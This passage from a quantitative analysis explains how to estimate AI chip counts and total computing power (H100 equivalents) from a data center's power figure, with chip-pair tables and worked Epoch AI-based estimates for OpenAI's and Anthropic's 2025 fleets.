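A chip that needs twice the power must therefore be more than four times as fast for the FLOP range to be wider than the count range. If it is exactly twice as fast, the FLOP range is 1, meaning either chip would give the same total FLOP/s.

The condition assumes that the chip with higher power is also faster, as newer chips usually are. When it is slower, F is below 1 and the FLOP/s range is always wider than the chip-count range, because a megawatt runs fewer of these chips and each one is slower.

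The next table tests some pairs, with the lower-power chip first.

| Pair | Count range (W) | W² | Speed ratio (F) | FLOP range | Wider range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, H100 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 2.0 | FLOP |
| H100, GB200 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 1.8 | FLOP |
| A100, GB200 | 2.3 | 5.1 | 8.0 | 3.6 | FLOP |
| H20, H100 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 6.7 | 5.1 | FLOP |
| H100, Ascend 910C | 1.04 | 1.07 | 0.72 | 1.44 | FLOP |
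| GB200, GB300 | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.0 | 1.06 | Equal |
| Trainium2, H100 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 | Count |
| Trainium2, GB200 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 3.8 | 1.6 | Count |
| Ascend 910B, 910C | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.2 | Count |
| TPU v5e, TPU v5p | 2.4 | 5.8 | 2.3 | 1.03 | Count |

Nvidia's main chips meet the condition from one generation to the next, but not by a wide margin. An H100 is 3.2 times as fast as an A100, and the condition requires more than 2.5 times. The FLOP/s range is only modestly wider than the chip-count range for these pairs, so even here "far wider" is an exaggeration. The H20 is the clearest case for the common claim, because confusing H20s with H100s changes the chip count by about 30% and total FLOP/s by a factor of five.

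The Ascend 910C row uses data from Huawei's Horinger data center. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the site has about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs in operation. Dividing the site's 170 MW and 81,000 H100e by 113,000 chips gives 1,504 watts and 0.72 H100e per chip. These are site averages, and the 910Bs lower them slightly. The conversion table's own figures for the 910C, 1,460 watts and 0.79 H100e, give a count range of almost exactly 1 and a FLOP range of about 1.3. With either set of figures, an analyst who confused H100s with 910Cs would get the count nearly right but substantially overstate or understate total computing power.

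Trainium2 needs 40% less power than an H100 and is about 34% slower, so the two chips have similar performance per watt. If a 100 MW site could contain either chip, an analyst should expect between 68,800 and 114,800 chips, but between 68,800 and 75,400 H100 equivalents (H100e). The difference between the two H100e totals is smaller than Epoch AI's uncertainty about Trainium2's efficiency.

Anthropic's fleet shows the same pattern at a larger scale. Epoch AI found that raising the assumed Trainium2 share of the company's power from 20% to 80% lowered the estimated computing power by only 15%, from 1.3 million to 1.11 million H100e. The same change would raise the number of chips by almost half, from about 960,000 to 1.43 million, if all of Anthropic's other chips were Nvidia's, in the proportions Epoch assumes for OpenAI at the end of 2025.

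The two Google chips come closest to the case in which the mix doesn't affect total FLOP/s. Epoch AI's chip sales data from January 2026 lists the TPU v5e at 225 watts and the v5p at 540, and its unit and H100e totals imply 0.20 and 0.46 H100e per chip. The v5p therefore uses 2.4 times as much power as the v5e and is 2.3 times as fast. Epoch found no published power rating for the v5p when it built its older cluster dataset, so the 540 watts is presumably an estimate. The count range of exactly 2.0 for the two Ascend chips is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the conversion table assumes that a 910B needs half as much power as a 910C.

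#### Sets of more than two chips

With a longer list of candidates, the two ranges can depend on different chips. If a site could contain A100s, H100s, GB200s or Trainium2s, the highest chip count comes from Trainium2 and the lowest FLOP/s total from the A100. The highest count is 2.4 times the lowest (1,148 ÷ 479), and the highest FLOP/s total is 3.6 times the lowest (1,210 ÷ 340). If the analyst can rule out A100s, perhaps because the building is too new, the ratio for counts stays at 2.4 but the ratio for FLOP/s falls to 1.8, which makes the count range the wider of the two.

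Adding a new chip can have the opposite effect. A Rubin GPU is about 3.5 times as fast as a GB200. For that pair, the FLOP range is wider than the chip-count range unless a Rubin needs more than 1.87 times (the square root of 3.5) a GB200's IT power, or about 3,900 watts. The test is therefore usable even though the conversion table has only a lower bound for Rubin's power. If the 100 MW site might contain Rubins, the upper end of its FLOP range could rise from 121,000 to almost 400,000 H100e.

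#### Whether the condition holds on trend

Long-run trends show whether the condition usually holds for chips of different ages. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on about 500 systems and fitted trends to those that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they came online between 2019 and early 2025. In those systems, performance per chip grew 1.6-fold a year and performance per watt grew 1.34-fold, so power per chip grew about 1.19-fold a year (1.6 ÷ 1.34).

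On these trends, two chips four years apart would have a FLOP range of 1.34⁴, or 3.2, and a count range of 1.19⁴, or 2.0. The study's other trends suggest a smaller gap between the two ranges. Each year, total power doubled and the number of chips grew 1.6-fold, so power per chip would have grown 1.25-fold. The square of 1.25 is 1.56, just below the condition's limit of 1.6.

The result is sensitive to the efficiency trend. The condition F > W² holds only if performance per watt improves by more than the square root of the improvement in speed. The square root of 1.6 is 1.265, so performance per watt must grow by more than 26.5% a year. The central estimate from Pilz and colleagues is above this threshold, but the lower end of their 90% interval, 1.25 to 1.43, is below it. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the improvement in AI hardware at roughly 40% a year, well above the threshold, while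 the 1.26-fold trend in Epoch's older guide is just below it. None of these estimates tests the condition exactly, because they cover different sets of hardware, and the figures from Pilz and colleagues describe 16-bit performance and include cooling. They suggest that the FLOP range is usually somewhat wider than the chip-count range for chips of different ages, but this may not hold for a particular pair.

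The choice of performance measure also matters, because it changes F but not W. An H100 needs 1.6 times the power of an A100 whatever the number format. Counting only 8-bit floating-point operations, for which the A100 has no hardware, doubles the FLOP range for that pair from 2.0 to 4.0. Using memory bandwidth instead of FLOP/s narrows the range to 1.05, below the count range of 1.6, because a megawatt of A100s has 95% of the bandwidth of a megawatt of H100s. The chip mix might therefore matter less to an analyst estimating how quickly a site could generate text than to one estimating how large a model it could train.

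### A false range of 18

One tempting shortcut is to find the range of chip counts first, then multiply it by the range of performance per chip. For the 100 MW site with A100s or GB200s, this gives:

- 108,000 chips × 2.53 H100e = 273,000 H100e
- 47,900 chips × 0.32 H100e = 15,000 H100e

The apparent FLOP/s range spans a factor of 18, five times the correct factor of 3.6. Neither end describes a possible site. The upper end combines the performance of a GB200 with the number of chips the site could power if they were all A100s. That many GB200s would need 226 MW. The lower end combines the performance of an A100 with the number of GB200s the site could power. That many A100s would use only 44 MW, leaving more than half of the site's power unused.

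The shortcut is wrong because the chip count and the performance per chip aren't independent: at a fixed power, the type of chip determines both. In the notation above, the shortcut gives W × F, but the correct answer is F ÷ W, so the shortcut overstates the range by a factor of W², which is 5.1 for this pair.

The same error is harder to notice in a simulation. A program that draws power per chip and performance per chip from separate distributions will sometimes combine an A100's power with a GB200's speed. The program should draw the type of chip, or the share of each type, and then look up both figures. Epoch AI's model of OpenAI's computing power works this way. It divides the electrical power among Nvidia's chip types, converts each type's portion into a number of chips, and then adds up the H100e.

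Multiplying averages causes a milder form of the problem. The midpoint of the two counts is 77,900 chips, and the midpoint of the two performance figures is 1.42 H100e per chip. Their product is about 110,700 H100e, 43% more than the total for a site that divides its power equally between A100s and GB200s. Such a site has more than twice as many A100s as GB200s, so its average performance per chip is well below the midpoint.

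### Shares by power, by count and by computing power

The formulas for mixed sites require shares of power, but sources often give shares of something else, and the difference can be large. Epoch AI estimates that in the first quarter of 2023, when the H100 was replacing the A100, Nvidia sold about 58,800 A100s and 56,500 H100s, excluding the versions it made for China. H100s therefore made up 49% of the chips, but 60% of the IT power that the chips would need and 75% of the computing power.

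A chip type's share of power is its share by count times its IT power per chip, divided by the sum of those products across all chip types. In an example from Epoch AI's documentation, with rounded figures, Nvidia sells one million H100s that use 1,500 watts each and one million A100s that use 1,000 watts each, so H100s account for 60% of the power and A100s for 40%. A company that added 100 MW with the same mix would add 60 MW of H100s and 40 MW of A100s, or 40,000 of each.

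For A100s and GB200s the difference is larger. Suppose an analyst learns that a 100 MW site's chips are "half A100s and half GB200s".

| What "half" refers to | A100s | GB200s | All chips | H100e | GB200s' share of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 33,200 | 33,200 | 66,300 | 94,200 | 69% |
| Power | 54,000 | 23,900 | 77,900 | 77,500 | 50% |
| Computing power | 84,200 | 10,500 | 94,800 | 53,100 | 22% |

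If a site has equal numbers of each chip but the analyst treats the shares as shares of power, the estimated chip count will be 17% too high and the estimated H100e total 18% too low. If the analyst instead treats shares of power as shares of chips, the count will be 15% too low and the total 22% too high. The errors in the count and the total go in opposite directions because a megawatt powers more A100s than GB200s, but the GB200s provide more H100e.

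Shares of computing power are the easiest to misread, since many published charts use them without making that prominent. Pilz and colleagues report that H100s passed 50% of the total performance in their dataset by July 2024. If A100s had supplied the rest, H100s would have accounted for only about a third of the electrical power and a quarter of the chips. In the table's last row, treating half of the computing power as half of the electrical power would overstate the site's total by 46%.

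A source sometimes gives enough other information to show whether a share refers to chips or power. Epoch AI's documentation for its OpenAI model gives a ratio of 1.48 Hopper chips to 1 Blackwell, without specifying whether this is by number or by power, and an efficiency of about 945 H100e per megawatt for the mixture. The conversion table gives 946 H100e per megawatt if the ratio is by number and 898 if it is by power, so it must be by number. Hopper therefore makes up about 60% of the chips but uses about 51% of the power.

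A share labelled as power may still need adjusting. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates power by multiplying the number of chips by their TDP, which leaves out servers and networking. For equal numbers of A100s and GB200s, at 400 and about 1,200 watts, this method gives the GB200s 75% of the power, but their share of IT power is 69%. Using the higher share at the 100 MW site would overstate its total FLOP/s by about 5%. This error is small compared with the others, and starting from the number of chips easily avoids it.

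### Adding the error in the power figure

The calculation so far assumes that the site has exactly 100 MW. Epoch AI expects its own power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value in 80% of cases. If the 100 MW figure is an estimate with the same accuracy, the true power is probably between 71 and 140 MW.

Both formulas multiply by P, so an error in the power figure changes the chip count and the total FLOP/s by the same proportion. If P is 20% too high, so are both results. If P could be off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, its highest value is 1.96 times its lowest (1.4 × 1.4), and both ranges from the chip mix widen by that factor. The ratio of the highest to the lowest estimate rises from 2.3 to 4.4 for the chip count and from 3.6 to 7.0 for FLOP/s. The FLOP/s range remains about 1.6 times as wide as the count range, however uncertain P is.

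An error in a chip's assumed speed changes the estimate of total FLOP/s but not the chip count. For example, the Ascend 910C's 8-bit speed is partly a guess, which can widen the FLOP/s range even when the analyst knows exactly which chips a site has.

#### Hard bounds and probability intervals

The wider ranges, 4.4 and 7.0, combine two kinds of uncertainty. A100s and GB200s give hard bounds, since no mixture can fall outside them if the list of candidate chips and the figures for each chip are right. The factor of 1.4 is a probability interval, and Epoch AI expects the true power to fall outside it about one time in five, so the combined ranges aren't hard bounds.

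To set hard bounds, the analyst would need one power level that the site could not exceed and another that it could not fall below. The upper limit might come from the building's electrical equipment. The lower limit is harder to establish, since an owner may leave part of a building empty. Cottier and Bye estimate that the cooling equipment on four buildings at Horinger could support 286 MW of computing equipment. Epoch AI's forecast for the same buildings is 216 MW, because it applies a reported rack occupancy of about 76%. Without that adjustment, an analyst would overstate both the chip count and the total FLOP/s by nearly a third.

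Cooling equipment is a poor source of hard bounds. According to Epoch AI, product specifications allow a cooling system's true capacity to be anywhere from half to twice what its model predicts. Epoch hasn't seen errors that large. Where it had another figure for comparison, the model's predictions were 77% to 118% of that figure, although Epoch had tuned the model partly on those comparisons. Someone who needed to be nearly certain would use the factor of two, but the top of the example site's FLOP/s range would then be about 14 times the bottom, which is too wide to rule out much.

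A probability interval is narrower because the errors are unlikely to all reach their extremes in the same direction at once. To calculate one, the analyst also has to decide how likely the different chip mixes are. The table below shows two ways of doing this for the 100 MW estimate. Both assume that errors in the power figure follow a lognormal distribution, in which the figure is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by the same factor.

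| Assumptions | Chips | Count range | H100e | FLOP range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power exactly 100 MW, any mix | 48,000–108,000 | 2.3 | 34,000–121,000 | 3.6 |
| Power wrong by up to 1.4 times, any mix | 34,000–151,000 | 4.4 | 24,000–169,000 | 7.0 |
| 80% interval: all A100s or all GB200s, equally likely | 38,000–135,000 | 3.5 | 27,000–151,000 | 5.5 |
| 80% interval: every split of the power equally likely | 48,000–119,000 | 2.5 | 40,000–127,000 | 3.2 |

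The last two rows use the same chips and the same power estimate, but one FLOP range is much wider only because the analyst spreads probability over the mix differently. Treating every split as equally likely implies that few sites have almost entirely one type of chip. A building that its owner fits out all at once with the newest available chip is more likely to have a single type, while a fleet that a company has built up over several years will usually be a mixture.

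A central estimate can also mislead when a site probably has only one type of chip. In the third row, the possible totals cluster around 34,000 and 121,000 H100e. A middle figure such as 77,500 would be far from both clusters, so it would be clearer to report two estimates with a probability for each.

#### Two published estimates

Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI shows how much narrower an interval can be when both the power and the mix are fairly well known. Epoch put the company's IT power at the end of 2025 between 1,441 and 2,291 MW with 90% probability, so the upper bound is 1.59 times the lower. It inferred the mix from Nvidia's sales, and uncertainty about the delay between chips' sale and operation changed its estimate of the fleet's efficiency by a factor of 0.83 to 1.16, a ratio of 1.40. Multiplying the two ratios would give 2.2, but Epoch's simulation gave 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e,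 a ratio of 1.75.

For independent errors that are roughly lognormal, there is a simple approximation that avoids running a simulation. Take the natural logarithm of each range, square the logarithms, add them, take the square root, and convert back. For OpenAI this gives:

√((ln 1.59)² + (ln 1.40)²) = 0.57, and e^0.57 = 1.77

That is very close to Epoch's result, but the agreement is partly luck, because Epoch's simulation also varied the overhead outside the servers and used lopsided power errors to allow for a small chance that OpenAI's figure included cooling. The approximation works poorly when a site contains one of two chip types and we don't know which, since the errors are then far from lognormal.

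Horinger has a much wider interval, although its chip mix is less uncertain. Cottier and Bye estimate 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000, which spans a factor of 3.9. They infer that about 93% of the chips are 910Cs. Even if all of those were 910Bs, the conversion table suggests that the total would change by only about 20%, so most of the uncertainty must come from other sources. With Epoch's usual error rate, uncertainty about power alone would give a 90% interval spanning a factor of about 2.4. Rack occupancy and the 910C's speed are also uncertain.

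An analyst can compare the sources of error to decide what to investigate next. For a site that could contain A100s or GB200s, identifying the chip would narrow the FLOP/s range from a factor of 7.0 to 1.96, while an exact power figure would narrow it only to 3.6. If the candidates are Trainium2s and H100s, the range starts at a factor of about 2.1, and identifying the chip would barely change it, but an exact power figure would cut it to 1.1. Identifying the chip would still narrow the range of chip counts, since the count differs by a factor of 1.7 between the two.

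## Working out which chips a site probably holds

Owners rarely publish an inventory of a building, so an analyst who wants to identify its chips has to work from other evidence, roughly in this order:

1. chip types that the owner or user has disclosed
2. the suppliers that the owner is known to buy from
3. the date each building opened, less a deployment lag (the time between a chip's sale and its operation in a data center)
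4. what those suppliers were selling in that quarter
5. the total number of each chip sold, as a cap

The list starts with evidence about a single site and ends with evidence about the whole market. A complete disclosure of a site's chips makes the other evidence unnecessary, but for most sites the estimate depends on the opening date and the mix of chips sold.

### Disclosed chip types

SpaceX has disclosed enough about its Colossus 1 site for Epoch AI to list, with little guesswork, 200,000 Hopper GPUs and 30,000 Blackwells there at the end of 2025. Few owners disclose this much, but some give a number of chips and a power figure without naming the chips. Dividing the power by the number of chips can then identify the type.

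CoreWeave, a company that rents out Nvidia GPUs, published such figures in March 2025 before listing its shares. Epoch AI used them in its estimates of who owns the world's AI chips.

| CoreWeave's fleet | Chips | Power | Watts per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running at the end of 2022 | 17,000 | 10 MW | 588 |
| Running at the end of 2023 | 53,000 | 70 MW | 1,321 |
| Added during 2024 | 197,000 | 290 MW | 1,472 |

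An A100 needs about 926 watts, so the 2022 fleet must have included many smaller cards, and the 2023 fleet must have been mostly H100s. The 2024 figure is only 1% above the 1,453 watts the conversion table gives for an H100. This close match supports Epoch AI's assumption that CoreWeave was reporting IT power, but doesn't prove it. If an H100 needs only 1,200 watts, as some server measurements suggest, facility power at a peak PUE of 1.23 would give the same result.

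Other disclosures list the types of chips but not their quantities. In April 2026 Anthropic said that it used Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. By October its prospectus also listed AMD GPUs, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Such a list narrows the candidates for the company as a whole, but any one site may hold only one of them, and a six-month-old list may already be missing a supplier.

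### The owner's suppliers

If a site's chips haven't been disclosed, knowing who owns it narrows the candidates. Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave rely mainly on Nvidia, while Google and Amazon use both Nvidia's chips and their own.

These habits are only tendencies. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Nvidia chips made up about a quarter of the computing power Google owned, and AMD chips made up about a fifth of Meta's, excluding the chips Meta designs itself. So someone who assumed that every Google building contained TPUs would be wrong fairly often.

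Estimates for rented sites can go wrong in a different way, because the company using a site may not have chosen its chips. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, which SpaceX had filled with Nvidia GPUs. Google agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX from October 2026, so some of Google's work now runs on Nvidia chips in a building that SpaceX owns. The building's owner may not have chosen the chips either. Oracle, for example, leases its data centers and spends most of its capital on the equipment inside them. The best guide is the company that bought the chips, but it can be hard to identify because rental agreements for individual sites are often secret.

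### The opening date and the deployment lag

New chip generations arrive so quickly that a building's opening date is often the best clue to which chips it holds. Epoch AI assumes by default that chips start running one quarter after they are sold. It assumes that a Microsoft site running by the second quarter of 2025 holds Nvidia B200s, and that a Google site that opened in the first quarter of 2026 holds a mix of TPU v6e and v7.

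Each building or phase should have its own date. Colossus 2 opened with 110,000 GB200s by October 2025 and had added a second phase of 110,000 GB300s by April 2026. Satellite images show when a roof goes on and when cooling equipment arrives, but not when workers install the racks.

There is little direct evidence about the lag. CoreWeave disclosed an installation time of about three months in early 2025. On its earnings call for the last quarter of that year, it said it had deployed over 50,000 Blackwells "within weeks" of getting access to the space. Epoch AI therefore shortens CoreWeave's lag from one quarter in the first half of 2025 to 0.4 quarters at the end of the year. The cost of idle hardware is part of the reason. CoreWeave added 260 MW in the last quarter of 2025, enough for roughly 120,000 Blackwells. At $35,000 each, buying them all a quarter early would have left more than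 $4 billion of hardware idle.

Delays can also affect a whole generation at once. In early 2025 many GB200 racks overheated, and cloud companies waited months to use servers they had already received. Assuming a one-quarter lag during that period would have overestimated the number of Blackwell chips in newly opened buildings.

A new building may also open with older chips. Amazon's Trainium3 became generally available in December 2025, but in April 2026 Anthropic expected "significant Trainium2 capacity" to start running that quarter, with large amounts of Trainium3 only later in the year. An analyst following the usual rule might have mistaken that Trainium2 capacity for Trainium3.

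Using one typical lag for every chip is also a simplification. Epoch AI gives an extreme example in which two-thirds of chips wait in storage for a year and the rest start work almost immediately. If the total computing power ever sold triples every year, as it did in 2025 when measured in H100e, 56% of it would be running at any moment. Applying a one-year lag to every chip would give 33%.

### The vendor's sales mix

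Once the analyst knows the supplier and purchase date, the supplier's sales that quarter show which chips the owner could have bought. Nvidia doesn't publish sales by chip, but its comments to investors are fairly specific. Epoch AI used them to estimate how many chips of each type Nvidia sold. Blackwells made up about a third of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the quarter ending January 2025, and nearly 70% of its computing revenue the next quarter.

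The formulas for mixed sites require shares of power, so these shares of revenue need converting. Dividing a chip's revenue by its price gives the number of chips, and multiplying that by IT power per chip gives the power. For Hoppers and Blackwells in 2025, the conversion makes little difference because, at Epoch AI's central prices, an H100 cost about $17.60 per watt of IT power and a GB200 about $17.80. It matters more when prices per watt differ. In 2023, an A100 cost about $13 per watt and an H100 about $21, so if the two had brought in equal revenue, A100s would have accounted for about 62% of the power.

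Suppose a 100 MW site, filled with Nvidia chips, opened in June 2025. The table leaves out Nvidia's chips for China and treats all Blackwells as GB200s.

| Assumed lag | Nvidia's quarter ending | Blackwells' share of power | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | April 2025 | 80% | 52,000 | 111,000 |
| Two quarters | January 2025 | 40% | 60,000 | 90,000 |

Assuming one extra quarter of lag lowers the estimated computing power by about 19% and raises the chip count by about 16%. A year earlier, the same change would have made almost no difference, because nearly everything Nvidia sold outside China was a Hopper chip. The lag matters most when one chip generation is replacing another, which happened quickly in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the B300 was earning most of Nvidia's AI revenue by the time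 Epoch AI published its data in January 2026, while the H100 was earning less than 10%.

The sales mix is itself an estimate. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells sold outside China through October 2025, while Nvidia's own totals were 4 million and 3 million. Using Nvidia's totals would raise Blackwells' share of the power from 46% to 52%, but average performance per megawatt by only about 3%.

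Errors can be larger for Google's chips because less is public about them. In January, Epoch AI (2026) revised its assumptions about when Google had moved from one TPU version to the next. The change raised the estimated computing power of all TPUs by 36%, but the estimated number of TPUs by only 5%.

A more basic objection is that a single building may not match Nvidia's overall sales mix. An owner usually fills a building with one or two types of chip, whatever else Nvidia is selling that quarter. The sales mix is a better guide to a large fleet that has grown over several years. For a single building, it is closer to a set of probabilities. At the one-quarter lag, the June 2025 site would more likely hold only Blackwells than exactly 80% Blackwells.

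### Total supply as a cap

No site or company can use more chips of a type than the supplier has sold. For all chips together, this cap is too loose to help much in estimating one company's computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), buyers worldwide had received about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those would have been running if chips started operating one quarter after delivery, or 12 million if they took two quarters. Even the largest AI developers used only a fraction of that.

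A cap based on one buyer's purchases is more useful. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle bought Nvidia chips equivalent to just over 500,000 H100s in the first three quarters of 2025, and that the Stargate site in Abilene held the equivalent of about 250,000 by September. Half of Oracle's purchases is a plausible share for its biggest project. If the site had seemed to hold 600,000, either the power figure or the assumed chip would have been wrong.

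Caps on one buyer's purchases depend on how the supplier groups its customers. Nvidia first said that its five largest cloud customers accounted for a little over half of its data-center revenue in the quarter ending January 2026. It later changed its categories and reported "hyperscale" revenue of $42.2 billion out of $62.3 billion for the same quarter, or 68%. The new category presumably covers more companies, and mistaking it for the same five would raise the cap by nearly a third.

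Sold chips may also be in storage. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave owned about 520,000 GPUs at the end of 2025 but had only 497,000 running. The gap was wider in computing power, with 852,000 H100 equivalents owned and 781,000 running, because the chips in storage were mostly the newest ones. For Google, which was growing quickly, Epoch puts the running share at about 69%. Smuggling can move chips to a different country from the one in the sales records. Chips that Nvidia has made but not sold matter less, since they aren't in the sales totals or in anyone's data center.

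#### When the cap comes from the sites

A cap is useful only if it doesn't depend on the estimate it is supposed to check. Epoch AI's figures for SpaceX's chips come from its own study of SpaceX's data centers, and its figures for Amazon's chips come partly from a similar study. An analyst who used those totals to work out what the same data centers contained would get the original assumptions back. Epoch says it uses only the independent parts of its ownership data for this purpose.

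Trainium2 shows how large the resulting error can be. Epoch AI first estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million of these chips. It based the estimate on two sites that Anthropic uses, which together held about a million, and on guesses about what share of all Trainium2s those sites represented. Amazon then disclosed that 1.4 million had "landed", and in March Epoch cut its estimate to match. The original estimate was about 1.8 times the number Amazon disclosed. An analyst who used it as a cap would have allowed 2.2 GW of Trainium2 sites when there were only enough chips for about 1.2 GW.

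An accounting mistake can also make a cap too high. In April, Epoch AI (2026) found that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice in its ownership data, which inflated the world total by about a million H100e, or 5%.

### OpenAI: 1,900 MW becomes 1.74 million H100e

OpenAI is a good test of the method because it disclosed its power but not its chips. It had 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes all of this powered Nvidia chips. OpenAI had signed deals for AMD, Amazon and custom Broadcom chips, but probably none of these chips were in large-scale use yet. Nvidia's annual report says that one "AI research and deployment company", which is how OpenAI describes itself, contributed meaningfully to Nvidia's revenue by renting from Nvidia's customers.

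OpenAI mostly rents computing on contracts lasting several years, so Epoch AI assumes that chips stay in the fleet once they arrive. It divides the power added each year among Nvidia's chip types, based on each type's share of the total power of all the chips Nvidia had sold, allowing for the lag between sale and deployment. It then converts each type's portion of the added power into a number of chips and into H100e. A simulation repeats the calculation many times, drawing each uncertain input at random.

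| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed power | 1,900 MW | – |
| Correction for rounding | 0 MW | −34 to +34 MW |
| Correction in case the figure is facility power | 0.99 | 0.73 to 1.05 |
| Correction for other errors in OpenAI's figure | 1.04 | 0.90 to 1.20 |
| **IT power** | **1,950 MW** | **1,441 to 2,291 MW** |
| Deployment lag | 1 quarter | 0.5 to 2 quarters |
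| Overhead outside the servers | 1.14 | 1.00 to 1.35 |
| **Computing power** | **1.74 million H100e** | **1.25 to 2.19 million H100e** |

The medians imply about 890 H100e per megawatt, between the H100's 688 and the GB200's 1,210. For the end of 2024, Epoch AI's model gives 384,000 H100e, or about 640 per megawatt, which is lower because that fleet was mostly Hoppers with some A100s. The difference between the two years' totals implies that the chips added in 2025 provided just over 1,000 H100e per megawatt, so about two-thirds of the new power must have gone to Blackwells.

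#### How much the lag matters

A longer lag means more of the chips installed in 2025 date from 2024, when Nvidia was selling few Blackwells. Epoch AI's range for the effect on efficiency, 0.83 to 1.16, would put the total between 1.44 and 2.02 million H100e.

The lag alone seems unlikely to raise the total by a factor of 1.16, because the chips added in 2025 would then have to provide about as many H100e per megawatt as a fleet made up entirely of GB200s, and Nvidia was still selling Hoppers that year. If the lag put Blackwells' share of the added power anywhere from a half to four-fifths, the total would vary by only about 12%. Epoch's range probably also includes the overhead outside the servers, which alone could change the total by a factor of 0.84 to 1.14. If so, the chip mix adds even less uncertainty here than Epoch's range suggests.

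#### IT power or facility power

The 10% chance that OpenAI's 1.9 GW is facility power widens the 90% interval considerably. In that case, Epoch AI divides by a PUE of 1.1 to 1.7 to get IT power. The middle of that range gives about 1,440 MW, almost exactly the low end of the interval. If OpenAI confirmed that it meant IT power, the low end would rise to about 1,700 MW and the ratio of the high end to the low end would fall from 1.59 to about 1.36, which would help more than any further work on Nvidia's sales.

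#### The estimate from spending

Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's computing power from its reported spending on cloud computing, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Because the fleet grew throughout the year, the annual total has to be converted to a year-end rate. If spending grew steadily, that rate was about $24 billion a year by the end of 2025. Dividing it by the hourly price of an H100e and by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the number of H100e.

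Epoch's estimate from spending is 1.64 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. It is only 6% below the estimate from power, though it uses neither the power figure nor Nvidia's sales mix. It also requires little information about the chips, since rental prices roughly follow performance. In August 2025, three-year rentals cost about $1.30 an hour for an H100 and $3.30 for a GB200, which is also $1.30 per H100e. For the same reason, spending is much less useful for estimating the number of chips than for estimating total FLOP/s.

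The two estimates agree less closely for the end of 2024, when spending implies 506,000 H100e and power implies 384,000. Their intervals overlap, so they don't contradict each other, but the spending estimate is 32% higher, which suggests that the near-match in 2025 was partly luck. Epoch prefers the power estimate because OpenAI disclosed its power for specific dates, while the spending estimate requires assumptions about growth within each year and the prices OpenAI paid.

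Neither estimate is likely to include the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI thinks these could add as much as 25%, so anyone comparing estimates of OpenAI's computing power should check whether each one includes these chips.

### Anthropic: three suppliers and a rival's power figure

Anthropic's chip mix looks much harder to work out, since the company used chips from three suppliers in 2025 and did not disclose the share from each. Its power is also less certain, because Epoch AI's starting figure of 1.4 GW comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI also pointed investors to an analysis suggesting that Anthropic was short of capacity, so it had a motive to make Anthropic's total look small. Epoch allows for IT power of 992 to 1,889 MW.

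The Trainium2 share is based on one very large site, Amazon's campus in Indiana, which is widely reported to be for Anthropic. It held about 700,000 Trainium2s at the end of 2025. At 871 watts each, they needed just over 600 MW, or 44% of Anthropic's estimated power. A site in Mississippi is probably Anthropic's too. Epoch AI settled on a Trainium2 share of 52%, with a range of 35% to 70%.

Amazon's total of 1.4 million chips sets a separate limit on how many Trainium2s Anthropic could have had. If Trainium2s made up half of 1.4 GW, Anthropic would have had about 58% of all Trainium2s, which is plausible for Amazon's largest outside customer. If they made up 80%, it would have had 92%. The limit also rules out some combinations that Epoch's simulation permits, because the simulation draws the Trainium2 share and the total power independently. At the top of both ranges, Anthropic would have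 needed 1.3 GW of Trainium2s, but Amazon had deployed only about 1.2 GW.

These limits have little effect on the estimate of total FLOP/s. Raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the median by only 15%. Epoch AI's final estimate is 1.19 million H100e, with an interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million, a factor of 2.04. Removing all uncertainty about the chips would hardly narrow that interval, because the power range alone spans a factor of 1.9.

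Spending supports this estimate less well than it supports OpenAI's. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, although, according to the memo, it had about three-quarters as much power. If its computing capacity grew steadily during the year, 1.19 million H100e would imply a price of about $1.03 an hour per H100e, compared with about $1.70 for OpenAI by the same calculation. Trainium2s and TPUs are cheaper than Nvidia's chips, which may explain part of the gap, and Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year. The power figure could also be too high. If Anthropic had paid OpenAI's price, it would have had only about 720,000 H100e, below the bottom of Epoch's interval.

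### Revisions and later changes

Epoch AI released both estimates in their current form on 3 September 2026, and its changelog listed no revisions as of 10 September. They are close to its more tentative May figures of about 1.7 million H100e for OpenAI and at least 1 million for Anthropic. Epoch had cut its Trainium2 total before releasing either set of figures.

The estimates describe the end of 2025, and Anthropic's fleet in particular has changed a lot since then. Colossus 1 alone added about 280,000 H100e of Nvidia chips. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, over 80% of its reported cloud bill for all of 2025. Estimating its current computing power requires a new power figure and a new chip mix; scaling up the old total isn't enough.

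### When the power figure becomes the larger problem

For both companies, uncertainty about power widens the FLOP/s interval more than uncertainty about the chips does, but for different reasons. For OpenAI, the purchase evidence was good: one known supplier, detailed quarterly sales data from that supplier, the power added each year, and a lag known to within a quarter or two. For Anthropic, the evidence about chip shares was poor, but this made little difference to the estimate because the candidate chips had similar performance per watt.

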